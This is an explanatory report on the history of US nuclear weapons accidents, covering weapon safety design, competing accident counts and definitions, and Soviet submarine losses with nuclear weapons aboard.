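# Nuclear Weapons Accidents as a Safety Record for Hazardous Technology

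## How nuclear weapons work, and what counts as an accident

A nuclear weapons accident is an unexpected event in which a weapon burns, explodes without releasing nuclear energy, goes missing, contaminates its surroundings or otherwise puts the public in danger. The United States has acknowledged 32 such accidents between 1950 and 1980. Bombers crashed with bombs aboard, crews in trouble dropped bombs into the sea to save their aircraft, and in 1980 a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the Defense Department's summaries of these events with comments. The summaries contain no case of even a partial nuclear explosion, but in many of the accidents the ordinary chemical explosive inside the weapon exploded. Whether that can cause a nuclear blast depends on the weapon's design.

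### Core, explosive and detonators

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of plutonium or enriched uranium. Each split releases neutrons, which may split other nuclei or escape through the surface of the metal. Before detonation, too many neutrons escape from the core for a chain reaction to continue. Compressing the metal makes each neutron more likely to hit a nucleus before escaping. The mass needed to sustain a chain reaction falls with the square of the density, so at twice the normal density, a quarter of the mass is enough.

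High explosive compresses the core. In the usual design it surrounds the core, with detonators spaced over its outer surface. Early bombs needed a lot of it, about 8,000 pounds in a Mark 6 according to the Center. The detonators have to fire almost together. A detonation travels through high explosive at roughly eight kilometres a second, so if one detonator fires a millionth of a second late, its part of the wave is about eight millimetres behind the rest. The uneven pressure pushes the core out of shape and breaks it up before much of a chain reaction, or any, can take place.

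This is why a crash does not by itself set off a nuclear weapon. Fire or impact may well detonate the explosive, but tends to do so at one spot, or at a few spots at irregular times. Something more has to go wrong to produce a nuclear yield. The core might be so close to critical that even an uneven explosion produces some yield, which designers try to rule out by requiring "one-point safety". Or the accident might activate the weapon's firing system, which takes power from a battery or generator, raises it to a high voltage and releases it into all the detonators at once. Safing pins, timers and the arm/safe switch, which blocks the circuit until the crew sets it to "arm", are there to prevent this. If crash damage imitated the steps of arming and firing in the right order, the detonators would all fire together, as designed.

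In a less clear-cut case between the two, the explosive goes off at several points without being triggered by the firing system. Donnell (2011), of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, noted in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that designers had to evaluate this possibility but that nobody had yet developed a design requirement for it.

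In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion in the first stage ignites a second stage. The first stage is what matters for accidents, because the second cannot burn without the energy from that explosion.

### From separate cores to sealed pits

In the first decade of the arsenal, the strongest protection against an accidental nuclear explosion was to leave the core out. Shortly before use, crews on the Pacific island of Tinian assembled the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A green plug then kept each bomb safe by shorting its electrical circuits, and the crew replaced it with a red plug before release. Later bombs carried the fissile material in a removable capsule, which the crew could insert in flight by hand or with a mechanism.

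An accident near Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico shows how well this worked. On May 22, 1957, a B-36 bomber was coming in to land when its bomb fell out, taking the bomb bay doors with it. The high explosive detonated on impact, destroyed the weapon, dug a crater about 25 feet across and 12 feet deep and threw fragments as far as a mile. Surveyors found no radioactivity beyond the lip of the crater. The capsule was still aboard the aircraft, and a nuclear explosion was physically impossible, whatever the wiring did. (The bomb was free to fall because crews at that time routinely removed a locking pin for takeoff and landing, so that they could jettison the weapon in an emergency. One safety measure had opened the way to a different accident.)

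In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, in which the fissile core sits permanently inside the high explosive. The design protected the core from the elements, needed much less maintenance and, as Donnell notes, suited the military's wish for weapons that could respond quickly to an alert. It also ended the separation of core and explosive, the one barrier that anyone could check by looking. A Sandia history of weapons safety, summarized in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), described that separation as safety achieved in a "visible and almost absolute manner". The Archive, a research group at George Washington University, gets government documents declassified, and much of what outsiders know about the change comes from its releases.

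Accident risk changed in two ways. Because the plutonium always lay against the explosive, any detonation or serious fire could spread it. An accidental nuclear explosion also became possible, though unlikely, and preventing one now depended on the geometry of the explosive and on switches and circuits.

In 1958 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that if a weapon's conventional explosive went off in a crash, plutonium would land outside the area endangered by the blast, and people might have to evacuate and clean up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of a nuclear detonation a "negligible factor", citing four separate control mechanisms that a detonation required, and in August an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Events in the 1960s proved Strauss right. The Chiefs' confidence is harder to justify because so little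 testing supported it, even though no accident has ever caused a nuclear detonation. Donnell writes that early safety rested on assumptions about what weapons would do in an accident, for example that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Some short circuits could instead lead to more dangerous faults.

### Always and never

Some people wanted sealed pits because a deterrent has to work, and a weapon stored in pieces, though very safe, takes a while to use. Commanders need a weapon that always explodes when the president orders it and never explodes otherwise. Writers on nuclear command call the tension between those demands the always/never problem. Every pin, switch or lock that stops a weapon from firing by mistake can also jam, or a frightened crew can forget it, on the day of a real order.

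A 1959 Sandia survey, apparently drafted by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, concluded that absolute safety was impossible, that safety was a matter of "playing percentages", and that some of it had to be given up to have useful weapons. The same month, General Thomas Power, who commanded the nation's nuclear bombers, asked the Air Force for a "point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. He judged an accidental detonation "extremely remote" and disliked some of the safety gear on his aircraft. Both men broadly accepted the trade-off, but Carlson was uncomfortable with it. He wanted the Pentagon to adopt a single policy covering every hazard and to send all accident reports to the weapons designers.

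Engineers eventually eased the conflict between safety and reliability by distinguishing normal environments, where a weapon must be both safe and reliable, from abnormal ones such as fire, crushing or lightning, where it need only be safe. A bomb in a burning aircraft doesn't have to work afterwards, so it can contain parts designed to fail under those conditions. It took years for such parts to reach the arsenal.

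### Airborne alert

The most demanding form of readiness was airborne alert, which kept some bombers in the air around the clock with nuclear weapons aboard. Bombers parked at known bases were easy targets for a surprise attack, and a ballistic missile would leave little time to get them off the ground. Aircraft already flying were expected to survive and could go straight to their targets. A 1958 Joint Chiefs paper held that part of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command under Power that operated the bombers, must stay on continual alert, "fully armed and ready for instant implementation of emergency war plans".

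Sealed-pit weapons suited airborne alert because they needed no assembly in flight. But the two developments compounded each other's risks, because the Air Force began carrying more bombs on long flights in large, fuel-laden aircraft just as the bombs lost the physical separation between core and explosive. According to the Defense Department's summaries, most of the aircraft accidents happened during airborne alert or ferry flights that moved weapons between bases. Ground alert, in which loaded bombers and their crews waited beside the runway, was a less exposed alternative, and the Air Force continued it after ending airborne alert in 1968.

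### Three outcomes that are easy to run together

No nuclear weapons accident on record has caused a nuclear explosion. The accidents did two other kinds of harm, which it helps to distinguish from the harm a nuclear explosion would do.

The simplest kind of accident is a conventional explosion. In August 1950, a B-29 carrying a bomb without its capsule of nuclear material crashed on takeoff at Fairfield-Suisun Air Force Base in California. Firefighters fought the blaze for 12 to 15 minutes before the bomb's high explosive detonated. The crash and explosion killed 19 crew members and rescuers, including General Travis, for whom the base is now named.

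Plutonium contamination can happen without any explosion. In January 1958 a B-47 bomber carrying a nuclear weapon broke a wheel casting on an overseas runway, ruptured a fuel tank and burned for seven hours. The Center took the location to be Sidi Slimane in Morocco. Firefighters left after the ten minutes their instructions allowed. The weapon's explosive did not detonate, but crews still had to remove the wreckage and the asphalt under it and wash down the runway. Plutonium is dangerous mainly when inhaled, so the harm depends on how finely the accident scatters it and who is downwind. According to the Defense Department, only two accidents spread nuclear material widely, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968.

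An accidental nuclear detonation would be far more destructive than other nuclear weapons accidents, and the response to it might do more harm than the blast. The 1959 Sandia survey raised the possibility that a government could mistake the explosion for "the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

### The official definition and the code words

The Defense Department's list of 32 rests on a written definition. An accident, in the 1981 wording, is an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that results in any of the following:

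- an accidental or unauthorized launch, firing or use of a nuclear-capable weapon system, by American or supported allied forces, that could bring on a war
- a nuclear detonation
- a non-nuclear detonation, or the burning, of a weapon or of a radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or radioactive component, including its jettisoning from an aircraft
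- a hazard to the public, "actual or implied"

The definition of an accident is broad in some ways and narrow in others. A B-47 that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 counts as an accident even though it carried no bomb, only two nuclear capsules in their cases. In January 1966, a nuclear warhead separated from its missile aboard the frigate USS *Luce* and fell about eight feet. The fall only dented the warhead, so the researchers who compiled the list classed the event as a significant incident and left it out.

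Code words let a unit report in a phrase how serious an event is. The Department of the Air Force's current manual, *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024), ranks the main ones roughly as follows.

| Code word | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Nucflash | An event that could create a risk of war, such as an actual or possible nuclear detonation, an accidental missile launch, or a nuclear-capable bomber off its approved course in a way that might look hostile |
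| Broken Arrow | An accident without that risk: a weapon burns, explodes, contaminates its surroundings, falls from an aircraft or endangers the public |
| Bent Spear | A lesser incident, such as damage that requires major rework, or signs that someone armed a weapon without authority |
| Dull Sword | A safety deficiency, such as possible lightning exposure, a broken safety rule or a faulty forklift |

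The Air Force (2018) reporting rules require units to report more serious events sooner, allowing five minutes for a first Nucflash report and fifteen for a Broken Arrow. *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts the best-known Bent Spear, in 2007, when crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 that then flew across the country.

The ranking mostly follows harm done or the risk of war, not how close a weapon came to a nuclear explosion. If a crew drops a bomb without its core into the ocean, that is a Broken Arrow, although the bomb could not have produced a nuclear yield. Arming an intact weapon without permission is, by itself, only a Bent Spear. Counting Broken Arrows as near misses therefore includes some events that were not near misses and leaves out some that were.

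The Department of Defense has also changed its definitions. Its *Nuclear Accident and Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (1993) removed theft, seizure and loss from the list of accidents and gave them a separate code word, Empty Quiver, but kept jettisoning. Its *Nuclear Weapon Accident Response Procedures (NARP)* (2013) restored loss and added any increase in the possibility of an explosion, which might well have covered some events the 1981 researchers excluded. Its *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2020) defines a "nuclear weapon incident" as an intentional act with suspected criminal or terrorist involvement. In the older usage, which most writing on the accidents follows, an incident is a mishap less serious than an accident.

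### Why the record draws attention

Few institutions have held anything this dangerous for so long, in such numbers and with such strong reason to avoid accidents. The accidents were frequent enough to study, and a fair number of the engineers' own post-mortems have been declassified. So people who ask whether an organization can be trusted with a hazardous technology, lately including people who worry about advanced AI, often return to the fact that bombs burned and fell but none produced a nuclear yield. Some take it as proof that discipline and good engineering work. Others, including some people inside the laboratories, suspect that luck played a part. William Stevens, a former Sandia official who wrote a history of the safety effort in 2001, wanted the public to understand that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", in a passage that the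 National Security Archive (2022) published after a records request.

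## How many accidents the United States has had

The official count of U.S. nuclear weapons accidents is 32. The Defense Department published that number in 1981, and no later official count appears to have changed it. Two private researchers put the number at about 66, and a 1967 military compilation has about a thousand entries for a single decade. The counts differ mainly because their compilers distinguished accidents from lesser mishaps differently, though the official list also omits some serious accidents.

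### How the official list grew

The Department of Defense's 1981 *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, which the Center for Defense Information reprinted, is the third version of a list that began in 1968. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, count 17 accidents in the first version and 27 by 1977. According to the department, however, the Air Force released 26 summaries in 1977, and officials wrote a 27th after a Titan II missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980.

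That explosion also set off a wider search, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog. In December 1980 and January 1981, researchers from the Defense and Energy Departments went through the records of the armed services and the nuclear weapons complex and applied the definition then in force to whatever they found. They added five accidents:

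- a bomb that a B-50 crew dropped over water in November 1950
- the crash of a Navy patrol plane in the Pacific in 1959
- an explosion at an Atomic Energy Commission storage site in Texas in 1963
- the loss of a Navy attack jet that rolled off an aircraft carrier's elevator in 1965
- an event in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968, for which the whole entry reads "Details remain classified"

Only the first of these five events was clearly an Air Force accident. The total rose from 27 to 32 because the compilers looked beyond the Air Force, and all five were already more than a decade old.

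The researchers also removed entries. Marks beside the summaries show that they kept 12 of the events on the 1968 list. The department explained two of the removals. One was a Titan I missile that had supposedly burned in its silo in Washington State in 1963 but had only fired a small retrorocket by accident. The other was the warhead dented aboard the USS *Luce*. If the 1968 list really had 17 entries, three more were removed without a published explanation.

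The list also had some details wrong. The first printing put the 1959 patrol plane in Puget Sound, and a corrected page in January 1982 placed it about 100 miles out in the Pacific. The summary of the first accident on the list, in February 1950, still places the wreck of a B-36 on Vancouver Island. Maggelet and Oskins write that after the crew bailed out, the bomber flew another 200 miles and hit a mountain on the British Columbia mainland.

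The department believed the list was complete "to the best of our knowledge", but acknowledged that the services had followed different reporting rules in the early years. The dates give some reason for doubt. The list has five accidents in 1950, none from 1951 through 1955, and 14 from 1956 through 1959. The gap may be real, but the arsenal was growing throughout it, and Maggelet and Oskins date one accidental bomb release to 1952. Even in 1959, Carl Carlson of Sandia had to collect accident data for his safety survey from what the National Security Archive calls "recalcitrant armed services".

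Since 1981, official publications have repeated the total or filled in details. *DoD nuclear mishaps* (Reese, March 1986), a Defense Nuclear Agency report for a course on the medical effects of nuclear weapons, lists the same 32 accidents. The submarine *Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968 with two nuclear torpedoes aboard. The Navy declassified part of the story in 1993, and the Energy Department included the accident in a list of unrecovered weapons in 1995. The sinking is almost certainly the event behind the blank 1968 entry. Other details have come out one accident at a time. In 2021, for example, the Energy Department released Sandia's reports on the 1961 crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, and on a Minuteman missile accident in South Dakota, which the National Security Archive later republished. The 2007 cruise missile flight was a Bent Spear and did not add to the total.

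### What happened in the 32 accidents

A recount of the summaries gives 19 accidents in 1950–59, 12 in 1960–69, none in 1970–79 and one in 1980. The table uses the department's descriptions to sort them by what the weapon or its carrier was doing at the time and by the worst thing that happened to the weapon.

| Activity | 1950–59 | 1960–69 | 1980 | High explosive detonated | Fire, no detonation | Lost, no detonation | Other damage or recovery |
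|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry, logistics or deployment flight | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Airborne alert | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other flight, or purpose not given | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ground alert, alert exercise or parked aircraft | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Missile in silo or shelter | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Storage or dismantling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
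| Aboard ship or submarine | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **12** | **1** | **10** | **10** | **6** | **6** |

A few entries could be classified differently. The "lost" column includes the two nuclear capsules that vanished with a B-47 in 1956, and the ferry row includes a transport aircraft that caught fire on the ground while refueling for a flight. The department wrote that fire destroyed the four bombs in the 1968 crash at Thule, Greenland, but the Center for Defense Information believed their high explosive had detonated. By the Center's account, high explosive detonated in 11 of the 32 accidents.

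The summaries fit poorly with two statements in the department's introduction. One is that the military never carries nuclear weapons on training flights. That may well have been the rule in 1981, but the list includes a B-50 on a "training mission" that flew into the ground in Ohio with a bomb aboard in July 1950, and two other bombers on simulated combat missions. The other is that most of the aircraft accidents happened on ferry, logistics or airborne alert flights. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 accidents, and only 11 clearly fit that description. Two B-52s that crashed with weapons aboard, in Kentucky in 1959 and near Yuba City, California, in 1961, may also have been flying alert missions, which would make 13. The department's statement holds only if some of the early flights with no stated purpose were also moving weapons, which is plausible.

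The accidents also came in clusters. All eight involving B-47 bombers fell in the 33 months between March 1956 and November 1958. The Center called the B-47 the most accident-prone of the nuclear-capable systems on the list, but it was also the most common bomber. The United States had 1,366 of them in 1959, compared with 488 B-52s.

### Half the accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion

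Eric Schlosser, a journalist who spent years researching nuclear accidents for his book *Command and Control* (2013), thinks that 16 of the 32 accidents "really could not have led to a nuclear detonation". He told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, that some involved bombs without their cores and others no nuclear material at all. His examples were the 1963 Texas explosion, in which 123,000 pounds of high explosive from dismantled weapons went off, and the 1950 crash of a B-29 into a mountain at Manzano Base, New Mexico.

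The summaries support his number. In exactly 16 of them, the department reports either that the weapon had no core in it or that no complete weapon was present. Fourteen of the 16 date from the 1950s, so removing them changes the picture a good deal:

| | 1950–59 | 1960–69 | 1970–79 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All official accidents | 19 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the 16 that lacked a core or a complete weapon | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

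On the full list, accidents became less common in the 1960s. But the number in which a missing core did not rule out a nuclear explosion doubled, because by then the military was flying sealed-pit weapons. The second row is still a generous count of dangerous accidents. It includes a bomb that sank with its aircraft in deep water, the loss of the submarine *Scorpion*, and the B-47 that burned in Morocco in January 1958. According to a 1967 military account discussed below, the capsule in the Morocco accident was inside the bomb but retracted from the position needed for a nuclear explosion.

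Schlosser argues that the definition excludes some dangerous events, such as a lightning strike on a Jupiter, a ballistic missile of the late 1950s and early 1960s. He told Drollette that such a strike would be more likely to cause a nuclear explosion than dropping a coreless bomb in the sea. Maggelet and Oskins record a lightning strike on a Jupiter in July 1962 and another on a Mace cruise missile in July 1965, neither of which is on the official list.

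### Accidents missing from the list

The clearest omission is an accident in January 1961 at Lakenheath, an American air base in eastern England. An F-100D fighter was on alert, carrying a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb. When the pilot started the engine, the fuel tanks under the wings dropped off by mistake and ruptured on the runway, and burning fuel engulfed the bomb. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's high explosive could detonate. Schlosser, who learned of the accident through a records request, says both governments denied that it had happened.

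The Lakenheath accident plainly belongs on the official list of Broken Arrows, because the list already includes a very similar one. In January 1959, at an unnamed base in the Pacific, another F-100 dropped its fuel tanks when the crew pressed the starter during a practice alert, and a fire followed. The bomb's core was nowhere near that aircraft, whereas the bomb at Lakenheath was a fully assembled thermonuclear weapon. Schlosser explains the omission by saying that accidents overseas are "easier to sweep under the rug". This can't fully explain it, since the list includes three accidents at overseas bases, though without naming the bases. British sensitivities may have mattered more than those of most other countries.

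The list also omits four failed launches from Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, when Thor missiles were carrying warheads for high-altitude nuclear tests. The failures were hardly secret. According to Maggelet and Oskins, *Time* magazine reported at least two of them, and the Defense Nuclear Agency declassified the background and issued a press release in 1983. Maggelet and Oskins don't know why the department left them out. A test warhead on a test flight may not have qualified, since the introduction to the department's list says the events involved "operational weapons".

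Other events left no visible damage, so an outcome-based definition could miss them. One of the documents Schlosser obtained describes a rocket-propelled version of the Mark 7 bomb that came off a Navy aircraft in the spring of 1960 fully armed, with its firing unit charged. Once that unit is charged, only the final switch has to close for the weapon to detonate, and a short circuit, a lightning strike or, in some older weapons, a fall of six or seven feet might have the same effect. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, told Schlosser that in 1960 he watched handlers at a NATO base pull the arming wires out of a Mark 7 while unloading it, which started the arming sequence. A weapons designer described another accidental charging at an air base in Florida. These last two accounts are recollections for which Schlosser gives no paperwork, and he argues that handlers rarely recorded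 such mistakes.

Officials also hinted early on at a larger number. President Kennedy took office four days before the Goldsboro crash. According to a *Newsweek* report that the Center for Defense Information quotes, he learned that there had been more than 60 accidents with nuclear weapons since the Second World War, including two accidental launches of nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles. The official list has 21 accidents up to and including Goldsboro, and no accidental launches.

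Maggelet and Oskins count about 66 American accidents, a similar number over a longer period. They reach it by using the department's 1957 definition, which had a note under "public hazard" covering accidents that caused "major mechanical damage" to a weapon without fire, explosion or contamination. This includes bombs that crews dropped on the ground hard enough to damage their internal parts. Their table of 28 additional accidents lists several of these, along with a tritium leak from a Jupiter warhead in Italy in 1961, a plutonium release at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas the same year, a shipboard fire off Vietnam in 1967 and the *Luce* warhead that the Pentagon had downgraded. The official 32, these 28, the four Thor failures and two test devices that lay unexploded underground in Nevada for years add up to 66, which is presumably how they reached the figure.

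Even that longer list is incomplete. The table has no entry for Lakenheath in January 1961, and none that clearly matches the charged Mark 7.

### The 1967 compilation

By far the longest known list is the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), a secret technical letter. The joint-service agency, which supported the military's nuclear weapons work, addressed it to commanders and others responsible for the weapons. Schlosser obtained the letter under the Freedom of Information Act and says it lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents over 225 pages, covering July 1957 to March 1967. When he showed it to Robert Peurifoy and William Stevens, two of Sandia's leading safety engineers during the Cold War, neither had seen it before, and many of the events in it were new to them.

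The compilation's thousand entries do not correspond neatly to a thousand events in ten years, because some entries stand for several similar events and some describe events before the stated starting date. The first 43 entries, which the agency classed as accidents, end with the midair collision over Kentucky in October 1959. One of them covers three crashes that match those of 1950, and another describes an aircraft crashing into a bunker of Mark 6 bombs, evidently the crash at Lakenheath in July 1956.

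Judging by the descriptions, about a dozen of the first 43 are on the official list. At least ten others involve inert training weapons, which contain no high explosive. Most of the rest involve real weapons that were dropped, crushed or burned. A hoist ran past its limit and dropped a Mark 6 while a crew was loading it onto a transport aircraft. A Mark 4 slid off a trailer on a turn and landed upside down in a ditch. Faulty wiring insulation and a faulty safety switch caused a Mark 17, one of the first hydrogen bombs, to fall through the closed doors of a bomber waiting to take off. An airman at the end of a 22-hour mission reached for the lever to open the bomb bay doors but released the bomb instead. In two separate cases, workers crushed a detonator while fitting parts to a weapon or warhead. None of these weapons exploded.

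Accidents with training weapons are informative because the weapons had real electrical systems. In six of the 43 entries, the bridge wires fired. These are the fine wires inside a detonator that set it off when the firing unit sends current through them. In the first entry, a crew lowered a Mark 6 training bomb from an aircraft without disconnecting the arming wires. The wires pulled out, as they would when a bomb drops over a target, and the normal firing sequence ran to the end. The agency added that it had heard of very similar accidents, with the same result, on three occasions.

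Agnew watched someone make the same error with a live Mark 7. The training bomb had its red arming plugs in, which a live bomb on the ground should not have had, so the sequence might not have finished in a real weapon. But the incident shows that the mistake happened more than once, and that the electrical system continued the sequence automatically after it.

For accidents on both lists, the compilation sometimes describes more damage or contamination than the public summaries do. The department's summary of the 1959 Pacific fire does not mention any damage to the weapon. According to the compilation, a parked fighter lost three fuel tanks, the front of the bomb's case melted and fell off, parts of the side panels melted away, and fire damaged some of the detonators, but the explosive was unharmed. The public summary of the 1958 fire in Morocco mentions slight contamination, which washed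 off, on one fire truck and one fireman's clothing. According to the compilation, bomb disposal staff also picked up radioactive particles on their shoes and clothes and carried them back to their home base in their car. The agency judged their exposure to be well below the health limits of the time.

The entries that follow, which the agency classed as incidents, are milder but not trivial. A dolly carrying a live Mark 6 broke loose from the truck towing it and rolled into a ditch. Had it turned the other way, it would have gone over a steep embankment. The agency knew of five similar cases with the same types of bomb and dolly. During a transfer between ships in rough seas, a Mark 12 touched the water, came off its hook and floated until sailors recovered it.

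### Where the figure of 1,200 comes from

Writers on nuclear safety often repeat that 1,200 nuclear weapons were in accidents between 1950 and 1968. Schlosser's *Command and Control* brought the number to the public, drawing on a study of abnormal environments that Sandia commissioned in the late 1960s. According to Schlosser, the study found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. The figure's usefulness depends on how the study defined "significant", which Schlosser does not explain.

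The figure of 1,200 counts weapons involved in both accidents and incidents, so it is wrong to quote it as 1,200 accidents. One bomber crash with four bombs aboard adds four to the count, and an aircraft sliding into a full storage bunker could add several more. The figure also can't simply be added to the thousand entries in the 1967 compilation, because the periods they cover overlap by almost ten years.

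### How often accidents happened

The official list averages about one accident a year from 1950 through 1980, but 26 of the 32 accidents happened from 1956 through 1968, and only one happened in the next 12 years. Part of the drop is real, because bombers stopped carrying nuclear weapons on airborne alert in 1968. Part of it comes from how the list defines an accident. The Air Force disclosed 125 accidents at Titan missile sites between 1975 and 1979, according to the Center, and in 1978 a leak of toxic oxidizer at a site in Kansas killed two airmen. None of these is on the list, presumably because no warhead was damaged. Documents from a federal court case in Hawaii reportedly listed 381 accidents and incidents with Navy nuclear weapons from 1965 through 1977, while the official list has just two at sea for those years.

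| What is counted | Number | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official list, without the 16 that lacked a core or a complete weapon | 16 | 1950–1980 | 0.5 |
| Official list | 32 | 1950–1980 | 1.0 |
| Maggelet and Oskins's accidents | about 66 | 1945–1989 | 1.5 |
| Official list, over the period of the 1967 compilation | 21 | July 1957–March 1967 | 2.2 |
| Accidents reported to Kennedy | more than 60 | 1945–January 1961 | about 4 |
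| Weapons in "significant" accidents and incidents | at least 1,200 | 1950–March 1968 | about 66 weapons |
| Accidents and incidents in the 1967 compilation | about 1,000 | July 1957–March 1967 | about 100 |

The fairest comparison in the table is between the two rows that cover July 1957 to March 1967, where the compilation has nearly 50 times as many entries as the official list has accidents. Training weapons and dented cases account for some of the gap, and the older events in the compilation inflate it slightly.

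A rate per year also doesn't account for exposure, the amount of activity in which something could go wrong. Dividing each year's accidents by the stockpile would give a rate per weapon, which must have fallen faster than the rate per year because the arsenal grew many times over between 1950 and the mid-1960s. The Center's figures allow a rough estimate for two activities.

The first is airborne alert. The Center put the number of B-52s in the air at 6 to 50, with as many as 70 at the peak in the early 1960s. Over the seven years from the beginning of 1961 to the Thule crash in January 1968, this gives 42 to 490 aircraft-years of flying. Three accidents happened in that period, at Goldsboro, Palomares in Spain, and Thule, which is one for every 14 to 160 years of continuous flight by a single bomber. The true figure is probably well inside that range, because neither the lowest number of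 aircraft nor the peak lasted for seven years. If the Yuba City bomber was also on alert, the rate goes up by a third.

The second is the Titan II force, which had 54 missiles on duty from 1963. By September 1980 it had accumulated roughly 900 missile-years and one official accident, at Damascus. By the Air Force's own broader count, there were 125 accidents in about 270 missile-years between 1975 and 1979, or nearly one for every two missile-years. That rate is over 400 times the official one, mostly because the broader count includes leaks and maintenance mishaps at the sites.

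The most useful count for estimating the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion would be the number of times a live, complete weapon began to arm itself or came close to doing so. Nobody seems to have kept such a count. The 1967 compilation includes these events but mixes them with reports of broken dollies and wet bomb cases. Schlosser told Drollette there was no way to say what the real number of accidents was, "other than 'a lot.'"

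## What is known of Soviet and other countries' accidents

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published anything like the American list of 32 accidents. Most of what outsiders know concerns four submarines that sank with nuclear weapons aboard between 1968 and 1989. The nearest thing to an official record is the *Inventory of accidents and losses at sea involving radioactive material* (2001), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compiled after members of a treaty against dumping waste at sea asked what radioactive material was in the oceans. The agency began in 1989 with published literature, then wrote repeatedly to governments. One of the inventory's two main contributors was a Russian specialist. The inventory does not cover accidents on land.

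### Four lost submarines

K-129, a diesel submarine, sank in the Pacific on March 6, 1968, about 1,230 miles from Kamchatka. (The agency's table gives April 11, but its notes give the March date.) It carried two torpedoes with nuclear warheads and three ballistic missiles. Soviet ships searched for it but did not find it. The US Navy found the wreck using sounds of the sinking picked up by American underwater microphones. In August 1974 the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA had built for the job, raised the bow. According to the agency, the warheads were in the three compartments that came up. Most American accounts say that the hull broke during the lift and the rest fell back.

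The agency marks K-129's nuclear material as recovered, but its table counts only two warheads, presumably those on the torpedoes, and omits the three missiles. It lists the two warheads' radioactivity as 37 billion becquerels (a becquerel is one atomic decay per second). About 16 grams of plutonium-239 would give off that much, but a weapon contains kilograms. Either the cores were enriched uranium, which is far less radioactive, or the figure is a rough guess. The agency says it has no detailed information on the radioactive contents of lost weapons.

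On April 8, 1970, a fire started aboard the nuclear-powered submarine K-8 in the Bay of Biscay when oil came into contact with the system that renewed the crew's air. The crew shut down both reactors, but the fire destroyed rubber seals in the hull and seawater came in. The submarine sank in a storm three days later, in about 4,000 metres of water. The agency's inventory lists "nuclear warhead(s)" aboard without giving a number, and records no monitoring at the site. Nobody has recovered the warheads.

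The ballistic missile submarine K-219 was submerged in the Atlantic in October 1986 when a fire started and an explosion in the missile compartment damaged its hull. The crew shut down one of the two reactors by hand. They tried for three days to reach port, and a Soviet merchant ship took the submarine in tow, but it sank about 1,000 kilometres northeast of Bermuda in 5,500 to 6,000 metres of water.

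The Soviet submarine K-219 probably sank with more nuclear warheads than all other known losses combined. Western accounts usually say it carried about 15 missiles and 30 or more warheads, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's inventory lists only its reactors. According to an often-repeated story, a Soviet expedition in 1988 found missile hatches open and missiles gone. The inventory doesn't mention a survey, so the story is hard to assess.

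Investigators have examined the fourth wreck, the *Komsomolets*, far more closely. The submarine, which had an unusually strong titanium hull, sank in the Norwegian Sea on April 7, 1989, after a fire in a stern compartment spread through the ventilation ducts. The crew surfaced, but 42 of the 69 men died, most of them in the cold water. The wreck lies at about 1,680 metres, with two nuclear-armed torpedoes in its damaged bow. Six years after the sinking, *The Komsomolets Disaster* (Montgomery, 1995), an article for the CIA, listed two reactors and "at least two" nuclear torpedoes, but later surveys found one reactor.

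### What surveys of the *Komsomolets* found

Early Russian expeditions found the hull of the Komsomolets cracked open. Justin Gwynn of Norway's radiation safety authority, quoted in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ (*Η απειλή του "Komsomolets"*, 2026), says one of the first surveys reported that seawater had reached nuclear material in the warheads. In response, the Russians covered the cracks on both sides of the torpedo compartment with titanium, sealed the torpedo tubes and filled the empty space inside. ScienceAlert dates the main sealing work to 1994. Russia also asked other countries for help, to a degree that Montgomery called unprecedented.

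In 2019 a Norwegian expedition sampled the wreck with a remotely operated vehicle. DSA's *Status of the sunken nuclear submarine Komsomolets* (2024), a summary by Gwynn's agency, concluded that the reactor was still releasing radioactive material and that its fuel was damaged and in direct contact with seawater. The highest readings came from a ventilation pipe, where the water held about 800 becquerels of caesium-137 per litre, roughly 800,000 times the normal level for the Norwegian Sea. Physics World reports that the releases are intermittent and that little radioactive material has built up around the wreck, most likely because seawater dilutes it.

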